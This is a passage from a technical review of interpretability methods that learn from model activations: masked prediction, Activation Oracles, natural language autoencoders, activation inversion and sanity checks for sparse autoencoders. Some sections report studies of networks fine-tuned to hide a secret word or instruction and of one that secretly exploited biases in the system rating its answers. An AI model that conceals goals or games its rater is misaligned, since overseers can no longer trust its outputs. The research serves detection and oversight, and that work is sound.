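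An ideal predictor's error adds little as a warning signal, because the next token is the only thing it can't predict, and the target network's output probabilities already measure how surprising that token is. Any other error in an imperfect predictor comes from that predictor's limitations.

Those limitations make it hard to say what belongs in each part. For example, at the last word of "The capital of the country shaped like a boot is", a language model may represent Rome. Nothing earlier in the sentence resembles Rome, so TFA would probably assign it to the new part. But the earlier activations and the word "is" fully determine it, so a powerful enough predictor would assign it to the predictable part. This is arguably the most interesting kind of information for interpretability, because the network computed it instead of copying it from the context or reading it from the current word.

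A researcher could look for such information by giving a simple predictor and a powerful one the same earlier activations and the current token. Anything that only the powerful predictor gets right is probably the result of computation. The powerful predictor might succeed just by imitating the target network, but the comparison would still show where the computation takes place.

### Does predictability come from the text or the network?

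Much of this predictability clearly comes from the text. Feature signals faded much faster when Haoyan Luo and colleagues mixed sentences from different documents. In *Future Lens*, accuracy for the token after next was 26% where GPT-J's confidence was below 30% and 95% where its confidence was above 90%, as expected if some passages are easier to continue.

Even for the same kind of text, predictability varies between networks and layers. Across the Pythia models, the median λ rose from 0.125 in the smallest to 0.338 in the largest. Larger models may keep track of context for longer, but using 16,384 SAE features for every model could also have affected λ. In Llama, TFA's predictable part was dominant in a middle layer but not in a layer about 80% of the way up. Lubana and colleagues suggest that later layers drop context they don't need to predict the next token.

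Neither comparison shows whether training made the activations predictable. A network with random weights would also produce related activations for related words, and its attention layers would also mix information across positions. Neither team seems to have included such a network as a control. Running TFA on one would be an easy test. If the predictable codes still divided stories into events, the division would probably come from the text rather than from anything the network had learned.

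## Can a model learn to read activations by predicting the text around them?

Researchers can avoid making a model predict vectors by showing it an activation and hiding text instead. For example, they can take the activation at "is" in "my dog is hairy" and train a language model to write the words before or after it. This is quite different from masking activations, since the model never predicts one, but researchers already use it to train practical tools.

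### What changes when the target is text

If a is the activation and x₁, …, x_J are the hidden tokens, the loss is

−Σ log p(x_j | x₁, …, x_{j−1}, a).

Each term of the loss comes from a softmax over the vocabulary, so the model doesn't have to average the possible answers. Massive activations can't dominate the loss either, because it measures errors in predicting words rather than activation values.

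Training a model to predict the text around an activation rewards it only for using information that helps it write that text. Suppose an activation contains both the numbers in a sum and their total. The model needs only the numbers to write the preceding text, so it can ignore the total, even though the total is what the target network computed.

A model could also do well in both directions by reconstructing the earlier text and continuing it as any language model would, without learning anything about how the target network uses the activation. This shortcut is possible because the text so far determines the activation in a left-to-right network, so the activation can't contain any information about the next words that isn't already in the text.

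### How an Activation Oracle works

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. Each oracle starts as a copy of the network whose activations it reads. For the open models, training changes only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. The prompt contains the activations' layer number, a placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

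Puglisi and colleagues had turned activations into letters, but an oracle receives the vectors themselves. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation v to the vector p at its placeholder:

p′ = p + ‖p‖ · v/‖v‖.

The added vector always has the same length as p, so the oracle can take activations from any layer without further adjustment, but this discards the information in the activation's length. When Karvonen and colleagues replaced p instead of adding to it, the vectors at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training.

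The training set has about one million examples, and 600,000 of them train context prediction, in which the oracle writes the surrounding text. Half of these use web pages and half use chat transcripts. The oracle receives either one activation or up to 50 consecutive ones, and must write up to 50 tokens from just before or just after the tokens that produced them. The two sets of tokens never overlap.

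The other 400,000 examples have labels. In 64,000 of them, the oracle answers questions about the target network's system prompt (its standing instructions), such as what tone the assistant has. The remaining 336,000 are yes-or-no questions made from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a target with 8 billion parameters and 90 GPU-hours for one with 70 billion.

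### Finding secrets

The main tests use networks that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep a secret. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles only on activations from the original networks, then applied them to the fine-tuned versions.

In the Taboo test, the network gives hints about a word such as "moon" but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a network's internals. On a test with a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%, but a simple prompting trick did better than both. About 97% of the time, the oracle correctly identified whether a network had learned to treat the user as a man or a woman.

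In a fourth test, the oracle received the difference between a fine-tuned network's activations and the original's. An AI agent used the oracle's descriptions to work out what the fine-tuning was about, such as risky financial advice. This worked about as well as an existing method that needs tuning for each task.

These scores depend heavily on which activations the researcher supplies. An oracle trained only on system-prompt questions scored 4.4% on Taboo with activations from the whole prompt, but 21.6% with just the one at the start of the assistant's turn. Choosing a better position therefore helped this oracle about as much as the full training set did. (The full oracle also did better with the single activation.)

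### What context prediction added

Karvonen and colleagues added the training tasks one at a time and tested twelve combinations of network and evaluation. The full mixture was best in ten and within the margin of error in the other two. But each new task also added examples, so these results don't show whether context prediction is a particularly good task.

A more careful experiment on Qwen3-8B trained two oracles on the same number of examples, 400,000. One used only labelled examples. The other used 160,000 labelled examples and 240,000 context prediction examples, and it did better on most of the evaluations. A third oracle, trained on all 400,000 labelled examples plus 600,000 context prediction examples, did best overall.

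This is good evidence that a model can learn something useful about activations from an objective without labels. It doesn't show that context prediction is generally more useful than labels, because the yes-or-no questions came from only seven datasets, with 48,000 examples each. The model may have had little left to learn from more questions of the same few kinds.

The benefit also varied between networks. For Qwen3-8B, context prediction greatly improved results on Taboo and on a test of personal facts. For Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B, an oracle trained only on system-prompt questions already roughly matched earlier methods on the secret-keeping tests. For Claude Haiku 3.5, which had learned to predict only preceding text, all the training mixtures did about equally well on the personal-facts test.

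### Better text or better questions

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) criticize the use of web text for this task because predicting how a web page continues requires information about the preceding text, but not necessarily about how the target network processes it. They replaced the web text with reasoning written by the target network. This raised the average score on their eleven tests, where guessing scores zero, from 0.244 to 0.274.

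In a separate test, they kept the web text and replaced only the system-prompt questions with better ones. This had a larger effect, raising the average from 0.244 to 0.310. To create the new questions, another language model split the target network's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part. It chose questions that would be hard to answer from the words of the first part but might be answerable from the activations. This is also a kind of masked prediction, since the second part is hidden, but the oracle answers a question about it instead of writing it out. Combining the two changes with activations from more layers and a stronger injection brought the score to 0.435.

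Bauer and colleagues also tried something closer to BERT's two stages, with mostly context prediction first and mostly questions afterwards. This was not meaningfully better than mixing the two. The context prediction loss falls very regularly with more training, but they warn that the oracle may only be learning surface statistics of the text.

Huang and colleagues had a similar problem with their Predictive Concept Decoder. It predicts the next 16 tokens of web text from the preceding 16 activations, but each activation first passes through an encoder that keeps only 16 active concepts out of 32,768. The prediction loss fell throughout training, but the concepts' interpretability improved at first and then levelled off after about 100 million tokens, and SAEs with 50 active features overtook them.

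The bottleneck did produce units that a person can inspect, which an oracle lacks. For instance, when the network had been told that a user was male, the active concepts included ones for the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A decoder trained with a frozen SAE in place of this encoder was much worse at answering questions about users, so learning the concepts through text prediction helped.

Despite these doubts, context prediction is still used. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an oracle for a newer network, Qwen3.6-27B. Context prediction on web text makes up 37.5% of the oracle's training mix.

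### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) also learns without labelled answers, but it has to describe the activation instead of writing the surrounding text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. The first receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second receives only z and tries to rebuild h. Both learn to reduce

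‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R is the second model. Gradients can't pass through the choice of words, so the first model learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

This loss doesn't require the description to make sense to a person, and some early runs drifted into garbled text. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the source text. The reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance after this first stage and 60–80% by the end of training. The unexplained variance roughly indicates how much of an activation the descriptions fail to convey.

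Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLA training prepares a model to answer questions better than context prediction does. They trained some copies of Claude Opus 4.6 as NLAs and others to write the text before an activation, then trained all of them on the same system-prompt questions. The NLAs did better than a copy with no preparation, but the copies trained to predict preceding text were often just as good.

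Context prediction also takes much less compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone took 576 GPU-hours (16 GPUs for a day and a half), over six times as many as training the oracle took for a network more than twice the size.

Too much context prediction caused a failure on one test. Oracles that had first trained on two or three million text sequences wrote out the preceding tokens instead of answering the question, even though they had later trained on questions.

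### Writing text that produces the activation

Many texts can produce similar activations, but context prediction counts only the original as correct. If the activation came from "the film was dull" and the model writes "the movie was boring", the loss penalizes this. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) start by predicting the preceding text, then switch to a reward that allows for alternatives. They call the result a maximally-activating-example metamodel, or MAEM.

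Given a direction v, the MAEM writes a text x, and the frozen target network processes it. The reward is the highest cosine similarity between v and any of the resulting activations h_t(x):

s(v, x) = max_t cos(v, h_t(x)).

The direction can be an activation, an SAE feature or a steering vector. For activations from new web text, with the average activation subtracted, the MAEM's texts reached a similarity of about 0.80 on the first attempt and 0.87 for the best of 64 attempts. The best match from a search through 10 million tokens of existing text reached about 0.60.

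A language model given the method's texts picked the concept behind a steering vector from ten options 96% of the time, compared with 93% for an NLA's texts and 61% for the text search's results. Context prediction therefore seems a reasonable starting point for this method, though its strict definition of a correct answer makes it a poor final objective.

### Reading or guessing?

An oracle might answer fluently by recovering the input text, which the researcher already has, and then using its own knowledge, instead of reporting what the network has inferred. Context prediction directly trains the oracle to recover text. In a summary published by Anthropic, Karvonen's team gives the example of a network that represents several facts about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle could make that inference itself and report it as the network's.

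Karvonen and colleagues reply mainly with an experiment based on PersonaQA, a test that Millicent Li and colleagues designed while studying whether such descriptions contain privileged information. The researchers invented 100 people, shuffled their favourite foods, sports and other attributes, and fine-tuned networks on texts about them. The input was only "My name is" and a name, so recovering the input would not reveal the person's favourite food. The oracles for open models answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without training, and the figure for Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35%.

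Some information must therefore come from the activations, though not much for the open models. The networks themselves could answer such questions more than 80% of the time. But they did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so the facts may not have been clearly represented.

This test is convincing because the oracle comes from the original network and has never learned the facts. Taboo has the same advantage. The hidden-instruction test is weaker because the prompt contains the instruction in base64, a standard encoding, and an oracle might recover the encoded text and decode it by itself.

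The most striking NLA result lacks this safeguard. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a network that secretly exploited the biases of the system that rated its answers. The network had learned about these biases from documents about an invented Oxford study, and the NLA's descriptions sometimes named the study. But both halves of the NLA began as copies of that network, so they may have already contained information about the study. This makes the descriptions weaker evidence of what the activations contained, though they were still useful for the investigation.

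Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an NLA can't copy its whole input, because its descriptions are shorter than the texts used in training. It still sometimes quotes sentences, and it often invents details. Its claims were more reliable when they were about the general topic rather than specifics, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. The researchers also edited a description to test whether it reflected something the network uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description mentioned this. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the network with the difference. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

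A MAEM's output is easier to check because anyone can run the text through the target network and measure how similar the resulting activation is to the direction. This shows whether the text produces the direction, but not which aspect of the text is responsible. A language model wrote worse descriptions of SAE features when given MAEM texts than when given examples from ordinary text.

For everyday monitoring, the most important comparison is between an oracle and a model that reads the text. Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle given 50 activations scored 2.1 out of 5 at predicting why a network was about to backtrack, slightly higher than the target network scored when asked about the full text. But the oracle, unlike the network, had special training. The researchers once gave a second model the same training with the text instead of the activations, and it did about as well as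 the oracle. They consider this result too uncertain to be strong evidence. If it holds up, oracles could still help locate information within a network or compare two versions of it, but they would be no better for monitoring than a trained model that reads the transcript.

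## How can one tell whether a learned representation is useful?

An activation is already a representation of the text, and usually a good one. For instance, probes on whole activations did as well as probes on all the units of Luo and colleagues' meta-model. A meta-model can't add information, because its representation is a function of the activations it receives. With unlimited labels and a flexible enough probe, the raw activations would do at least as well. The meta-model can only make information easier to use, so that a probe needs fewer labels or a person can interpret single units. A fair test is whether it does this better than simpler methods.

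### Six comparisons

| Compare the meta-model with | A tie would suggest that |
|---|---|
| Raw activations | the meta-model made nothing easier to read |
| PCA on the same unlabelled activations | linear compression is enough |
| An SAE trained on the same activations | masking has no advantage over the standard method |
| The same meta-model, untrained | any benefit comes from the architecture |
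| The same meta-model, trained only with labels | the unlabelled stage was unnecessary |
| A model that reads only the input text | the activations were unnecessary |

The competing probe has to read raw activations from the same cells of the grid as the meta-model. If the meta-model reads a whole sentence and the probe reads only the activation of the last word, the meta-model may do better just because it has more input.

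Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) thoroughly compared SAE features with raw activations in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 labelled yes-or-no tasks, apparently the ones that Luo and colleagues later adopted. They expected SAE features to help most when labels were few, unbalanced or partly wrong, or when the test data differed from the training data. For each task, they trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token, using five ordinary methods such as logistic regression and PCA followed by regression. They also trained probes on the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between positive and negative examples.

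To imitate what a practitioner could do, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best validation score for each task and recorded only that method's test score. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the methods. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement at any number of examples from 2 to 1,024, or at any balance of positive and negative examples. Validation scores were no longer reliable when labels were wrong or the test data had shifted, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression on raw activations, and logistic regression did better on average.

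Masked prediction has many settings to try, so choosing them on validation data rather than test data is especially important. If a researcher trains 50 equally good meta-models with different masks, and chance moves each test score by about 0.01, the best of the 50 scores will be about 0.02 too high.

An untrained meta-model is a stronger baseline than it sounds, because it computes thousands of random combinations of its input and a probe can pick out the useful ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested a similar baseline using SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. They froze the dictionary directions at random values in one version, and the weights that determine when each feature is active in another. In a milder version, each direction could move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting value had to stay at 0.8 or more. These restricted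 SAEs scored 0.87 for automatic interpretability and 0.69 for probing with a few features, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normal SAEs.

The milder version can still learn a lot, because a direction that starts at right angles to a concept can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it before hitting the limit, and the rest of the SAE trains freely. Even so, these scores barely differ between a dictionary that was free to find the right directions and one that wasn't.

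### A target network that has learned nothing

A researcher can also randomize the target network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three random versions of each. In the first, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The second was the same but kept the trained word vectors, and the third was the model before its first training step. As a negative control, they ran the trained model on random vectors instead of word vectors, drawing a new one for every token so that no word had a consistent representation.

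A language model explained 100 sampled features from each SAE, based on the texts that activated each feature most. It then judged, from the explanation alone, whether marked tokens in other texts activated the feature. In Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the negative control scored close to chance. The gap in scores was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separated a trained one-layer network from a random one. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for trained and random networks.

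Some of the random networks' features responded to specific words, such as "Fest" or "trainers". A network with random weights still gives a word similar vectors each time it appears, so an SAE can find features for single words, and an explanation that mentions the word is correct. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but in random networks it did not. They conclude that high interpretability scores don't show that an SAE has found computation the network learned, though they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

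The same control would work for masked prediction. A researcher would train one meta-model on the real target and an identical one on a randomized copy, with the same text and masks. The randomized network also has a residual stream, so its meta-model can still copy neighbouring layers, recover words from their vectors and use information leaked through normalization. That meta-model's performance can't depend on computation the target learned.

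The trained and random networks should be compared by how much the meta-model improves on each network's raw activations. Suppose that, with 64 labels, the meta-model raises a probe's AUC from 0.80 to 0.86 on the trained network and from 0.60 to 0.66 on the random one. The trained network's activations are much more informative, but the meta-model adds 0.06 in both cases, so its contribution probably comes from regularities in the text. If it added only 0.01 on the random network, it would more likely have learned something specific to the trained one. Keeping the trained word vectors in the random network makes the control stricter, because those vectors already contain much of the trained network's information about words.

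### A reader that has only the text

*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines whether descriptions of activations reveal anything that the input text does not. It tests two predecessors of Activation Oracles. LIT trains a language model to answer questions about activations, and Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model's prompt without training the model further.

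The first test used questions from earlier evaluations of such methods, for example which currency a country uses. The control was the same language model, given the text and the question but no activations.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

Correct answers to these questions can't show that a method reads anything beyond the text. Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from one layer's activations, and had an ordinary Llama model answer the questions from the reconstructed text. This approach matched or beat LIT on four of the six kinds of question, so LIT could have answered many of them by recovering the text.

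Their third test was PersonaQA, a set of facts about invented people that Karvonen and colleagues later used. When the facts fitted the names, LIT identified a person's country 72% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, it scored at most 8% on each of the five questions about favourite things. In a version where the answers were also invented, LIT and Patchscopes both scored zero, even when LIT's model had first been trained on texts about those people. A linear probe reached 25%, compared with 10% for guessing, so the activations did contain some of the information.

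The probe had an easier task because it chose from a short list, while the other methods had to write the answer. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles have since done better on the shuffled facts. But a high score on an ordinary benchmark isn't enough to show that a method reads what the target network has computed.

Any meta-model that learns by predicting from context picks up some knowledge of language, even if it never writes text. If a probe on its representation detects that two sentences contradict each other, the meta-model may have inferred the contradiction from the words, and the target network may not have represented it.

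One control is to train a text encoder of the same size on the same documents, using ordinary masked prediction, and fit the same probes to it. Another is to adapt PersonaQA by training the meta-model on the original target, then teaching the target new facts and checking whether the meta-model makes those facts easier to read from the new activations.

### What PCA and its relatives already achieve

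Simple methods can also learn from unlabelled activations. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, describe LOTUS, which detects false answers from a language model. For every answer, LOTUS records the highest value that each coordinate reaches across the answer's tokens, in nine middle layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, this gives a table X with 9 rows and 3,584 columns. LOTUS reduces it to a table G with 5 rows and 64 columns:

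G = AᵀXB.

The columns of A are five directions across layers, and the columns of B are 64 directions across coordinates. LOTUS chooses them to preserve as much of the tables' squared size as possible, which amounts to running a form of PCA separately on layers and coordinates. LOTUS does the same with near-extreme values and with changes between layers, which gives 896 numbers per answer. Only the final classifier, a collection of decision trees, learns from labels.

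Sharma and colleagues varied the number of labelled training questions and compared LOTUS with ordinary PCA of the same width. The table gives the AUC averaged over two language models and two question sets.

| Share of training questions | LOTUS | Ordinary PCA |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.753 | 0.744 |
| 10% | 0.797 | 0.769 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.816 |
| 50% | 0.849 | 0.837 |
| 100% | 0.868 | 0.865 |

The smallest training sets had at most about 30 questions, with ten labelled answers each. With all the training questions, even a random projection to 896 numbers was only 0.024 to 0.052 worse than LOTUS. LOTUS did at least as well as ACT-ViT, a transformer trained on labelled activations, in six of eight comparisons. A masked meta-model would have to improve on these results to be worth training.

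The researchers refitted A and B on each smaller training set, so the experiment doesn't measure the value of plentiful unlabelled data. Fitting A and B on all the activations might have made LOTUS better with few labels. The researchers also didn't train the classifier on unreduced activations, so it is unclear whether the reduction helped.

Some of the signal comes from the words themselves. On the TruthfulQA question set, a classifier using only Qwen's word vectors, before any layer had processed them, reached an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.88 for the best layer. How the researchers split the data mattered about as much. LOTUS's scores rose by 0.02 to 0.12 when answers to the same question could appear in both the training and test sets, presumably because the classifier could recognize the questions.

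### Low error, poor representation

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much massive activations distort the scores of SAEs. If one direction accounts for a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of the rest ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w).

Their SAEs for Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the largest direction.

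An SAE can also have a low error but learn the wrong dictionary when no direction dominates. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations of 100 numbers, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

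Masked prediction probably has the same bias. A concept that appears in one of every 10,000 activations hardly affects the average loss, although it may be the one a safety researcher is looking for. Artificial data of this kind would be an easy first test of a masked meta-model, because the researcher knows which concepts the model should find. Researchers can rarely check this with real data, and Dordevic's work on weights showed that better reconstruction does not always bring better results on other tasks.

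### Changing the target network

To find out whether the target network responds to a feature, a researcher has to change the feature and observe the network's behaviour. Suppose one unit of a masked meta-model seems to track whether the text is in French. The researcher could have the meta-model predict an activation twice, once normally and once with that unit increased, and add the difference to the target's real activation. If the target then switches to French but stays on the same topic, later layers respond to what the unit represents. Adding a random vector of the same length should not have this effect. Comparing the result with the effect of adding a direction found by an ordinary probe is a harder test, because that direction might work just as well and finding it doesn't require a meta-model.

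Causal tests need these comparisons as much as probes do. Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAE features allow precise edits to a network's behaviour, and their restricted SAEs scored 0.73, while fully trained ones scored 0.72. A successful edit shows that a direction can influence the network, but not that training found one of the network's own units or that the network normally uses that direction.

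Removing features can be misleading too. Delisle and Tan removed each SAE feature in turn and measured how much the target's loss on text increased. In five models, about 44 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

SAEs often rebuild the largest direction from several features whose other parts cancel. For example, an SAE might rebuild (2, 0) as (1, 0.5) + (1, −0.5). Removing the first feature leaves (1, −0.5), so the target receives −0.5 in a coordinate that was zero. Most of the damage from removing features came from broken cancellations like this. When Delisle and Tan removed the largest direction before training and added it back afterwards, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred. Anyone who ranks a meta-model's units by the damage their removal causes should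 check that the same units appear in a second training run.

### An experiment that could fail

A first experiment could use Llama 3.1 8B as the target and record layer 16 of its 32 layers on 100 million tokens of web text. After dropping the first token of each document and standardizing the activations, the researcher would split each activation of 4,096 numbers into 16 parts and use k-means to build a codebook of 1,024 entries for each part. A second transformer, the meta-model, would take 128 consecutive activations with 30% of them hidden in spans of five, and predict the hidden codes. Later activations contain information about the words at the hidden positions, which makes the task easier, but the meta-model still has to infer what layer 16 would contain for those words in that context.

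The researcher should first compare the meta-model's loss on new text with that of a linear model that reads the same visible activations. If the meta-model's loss is no lower, the researcher should change the mask or the meta-model before going further.

The next stage needs about 40 labelled yes-or-no tasks, chosen before training. Half could concern the text, such as its sentiment, and half could concern the target's behaviour, such as whether its answer will be correct. No document or question should appear in both the training and test sets. The meta-model would now receive complete activations. The researcher would train probes on its representation and on the six alternatives, using 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 labels.

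The main result would be for 64 labels. Following Kantamneni and colleagues' procedure, the researcher would use cross-validation on those labels to choose a method for each task, first from the alternatives alone and then with the meta-model included. The researcher might decide in advance that an average gain of 0.02 in test AUC is worth having. If gains vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.04, the 95% confidence interval for 40 tasks is about ±0.013, narrow enough to detect such a gain. Two more training runs would show whether the result depends on the random initialization, and a run on a randomized target would show whether it depends on what the target has learned. Causal tests take more work, so the researcher could run them later, and only on the tasks where the meta-model helps.

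Suppose the meta-model predicts hidden codes much better than the linear model, but including it raises the average AUC by only 0.002, with an interval from −0.011 to 0.015. This would count against the idea, because the meta-model had learned its training task and the interval excludes a gain of 0.02. The same result would be much weaker evidence if the prediction loss were poor, since that particular mask or meta-model could be at fault. A gain of 0.03 that also appeared on the randomized target would be harder to classify, because the meta-model would be worth using to save labels but would show little about what Llama learned.
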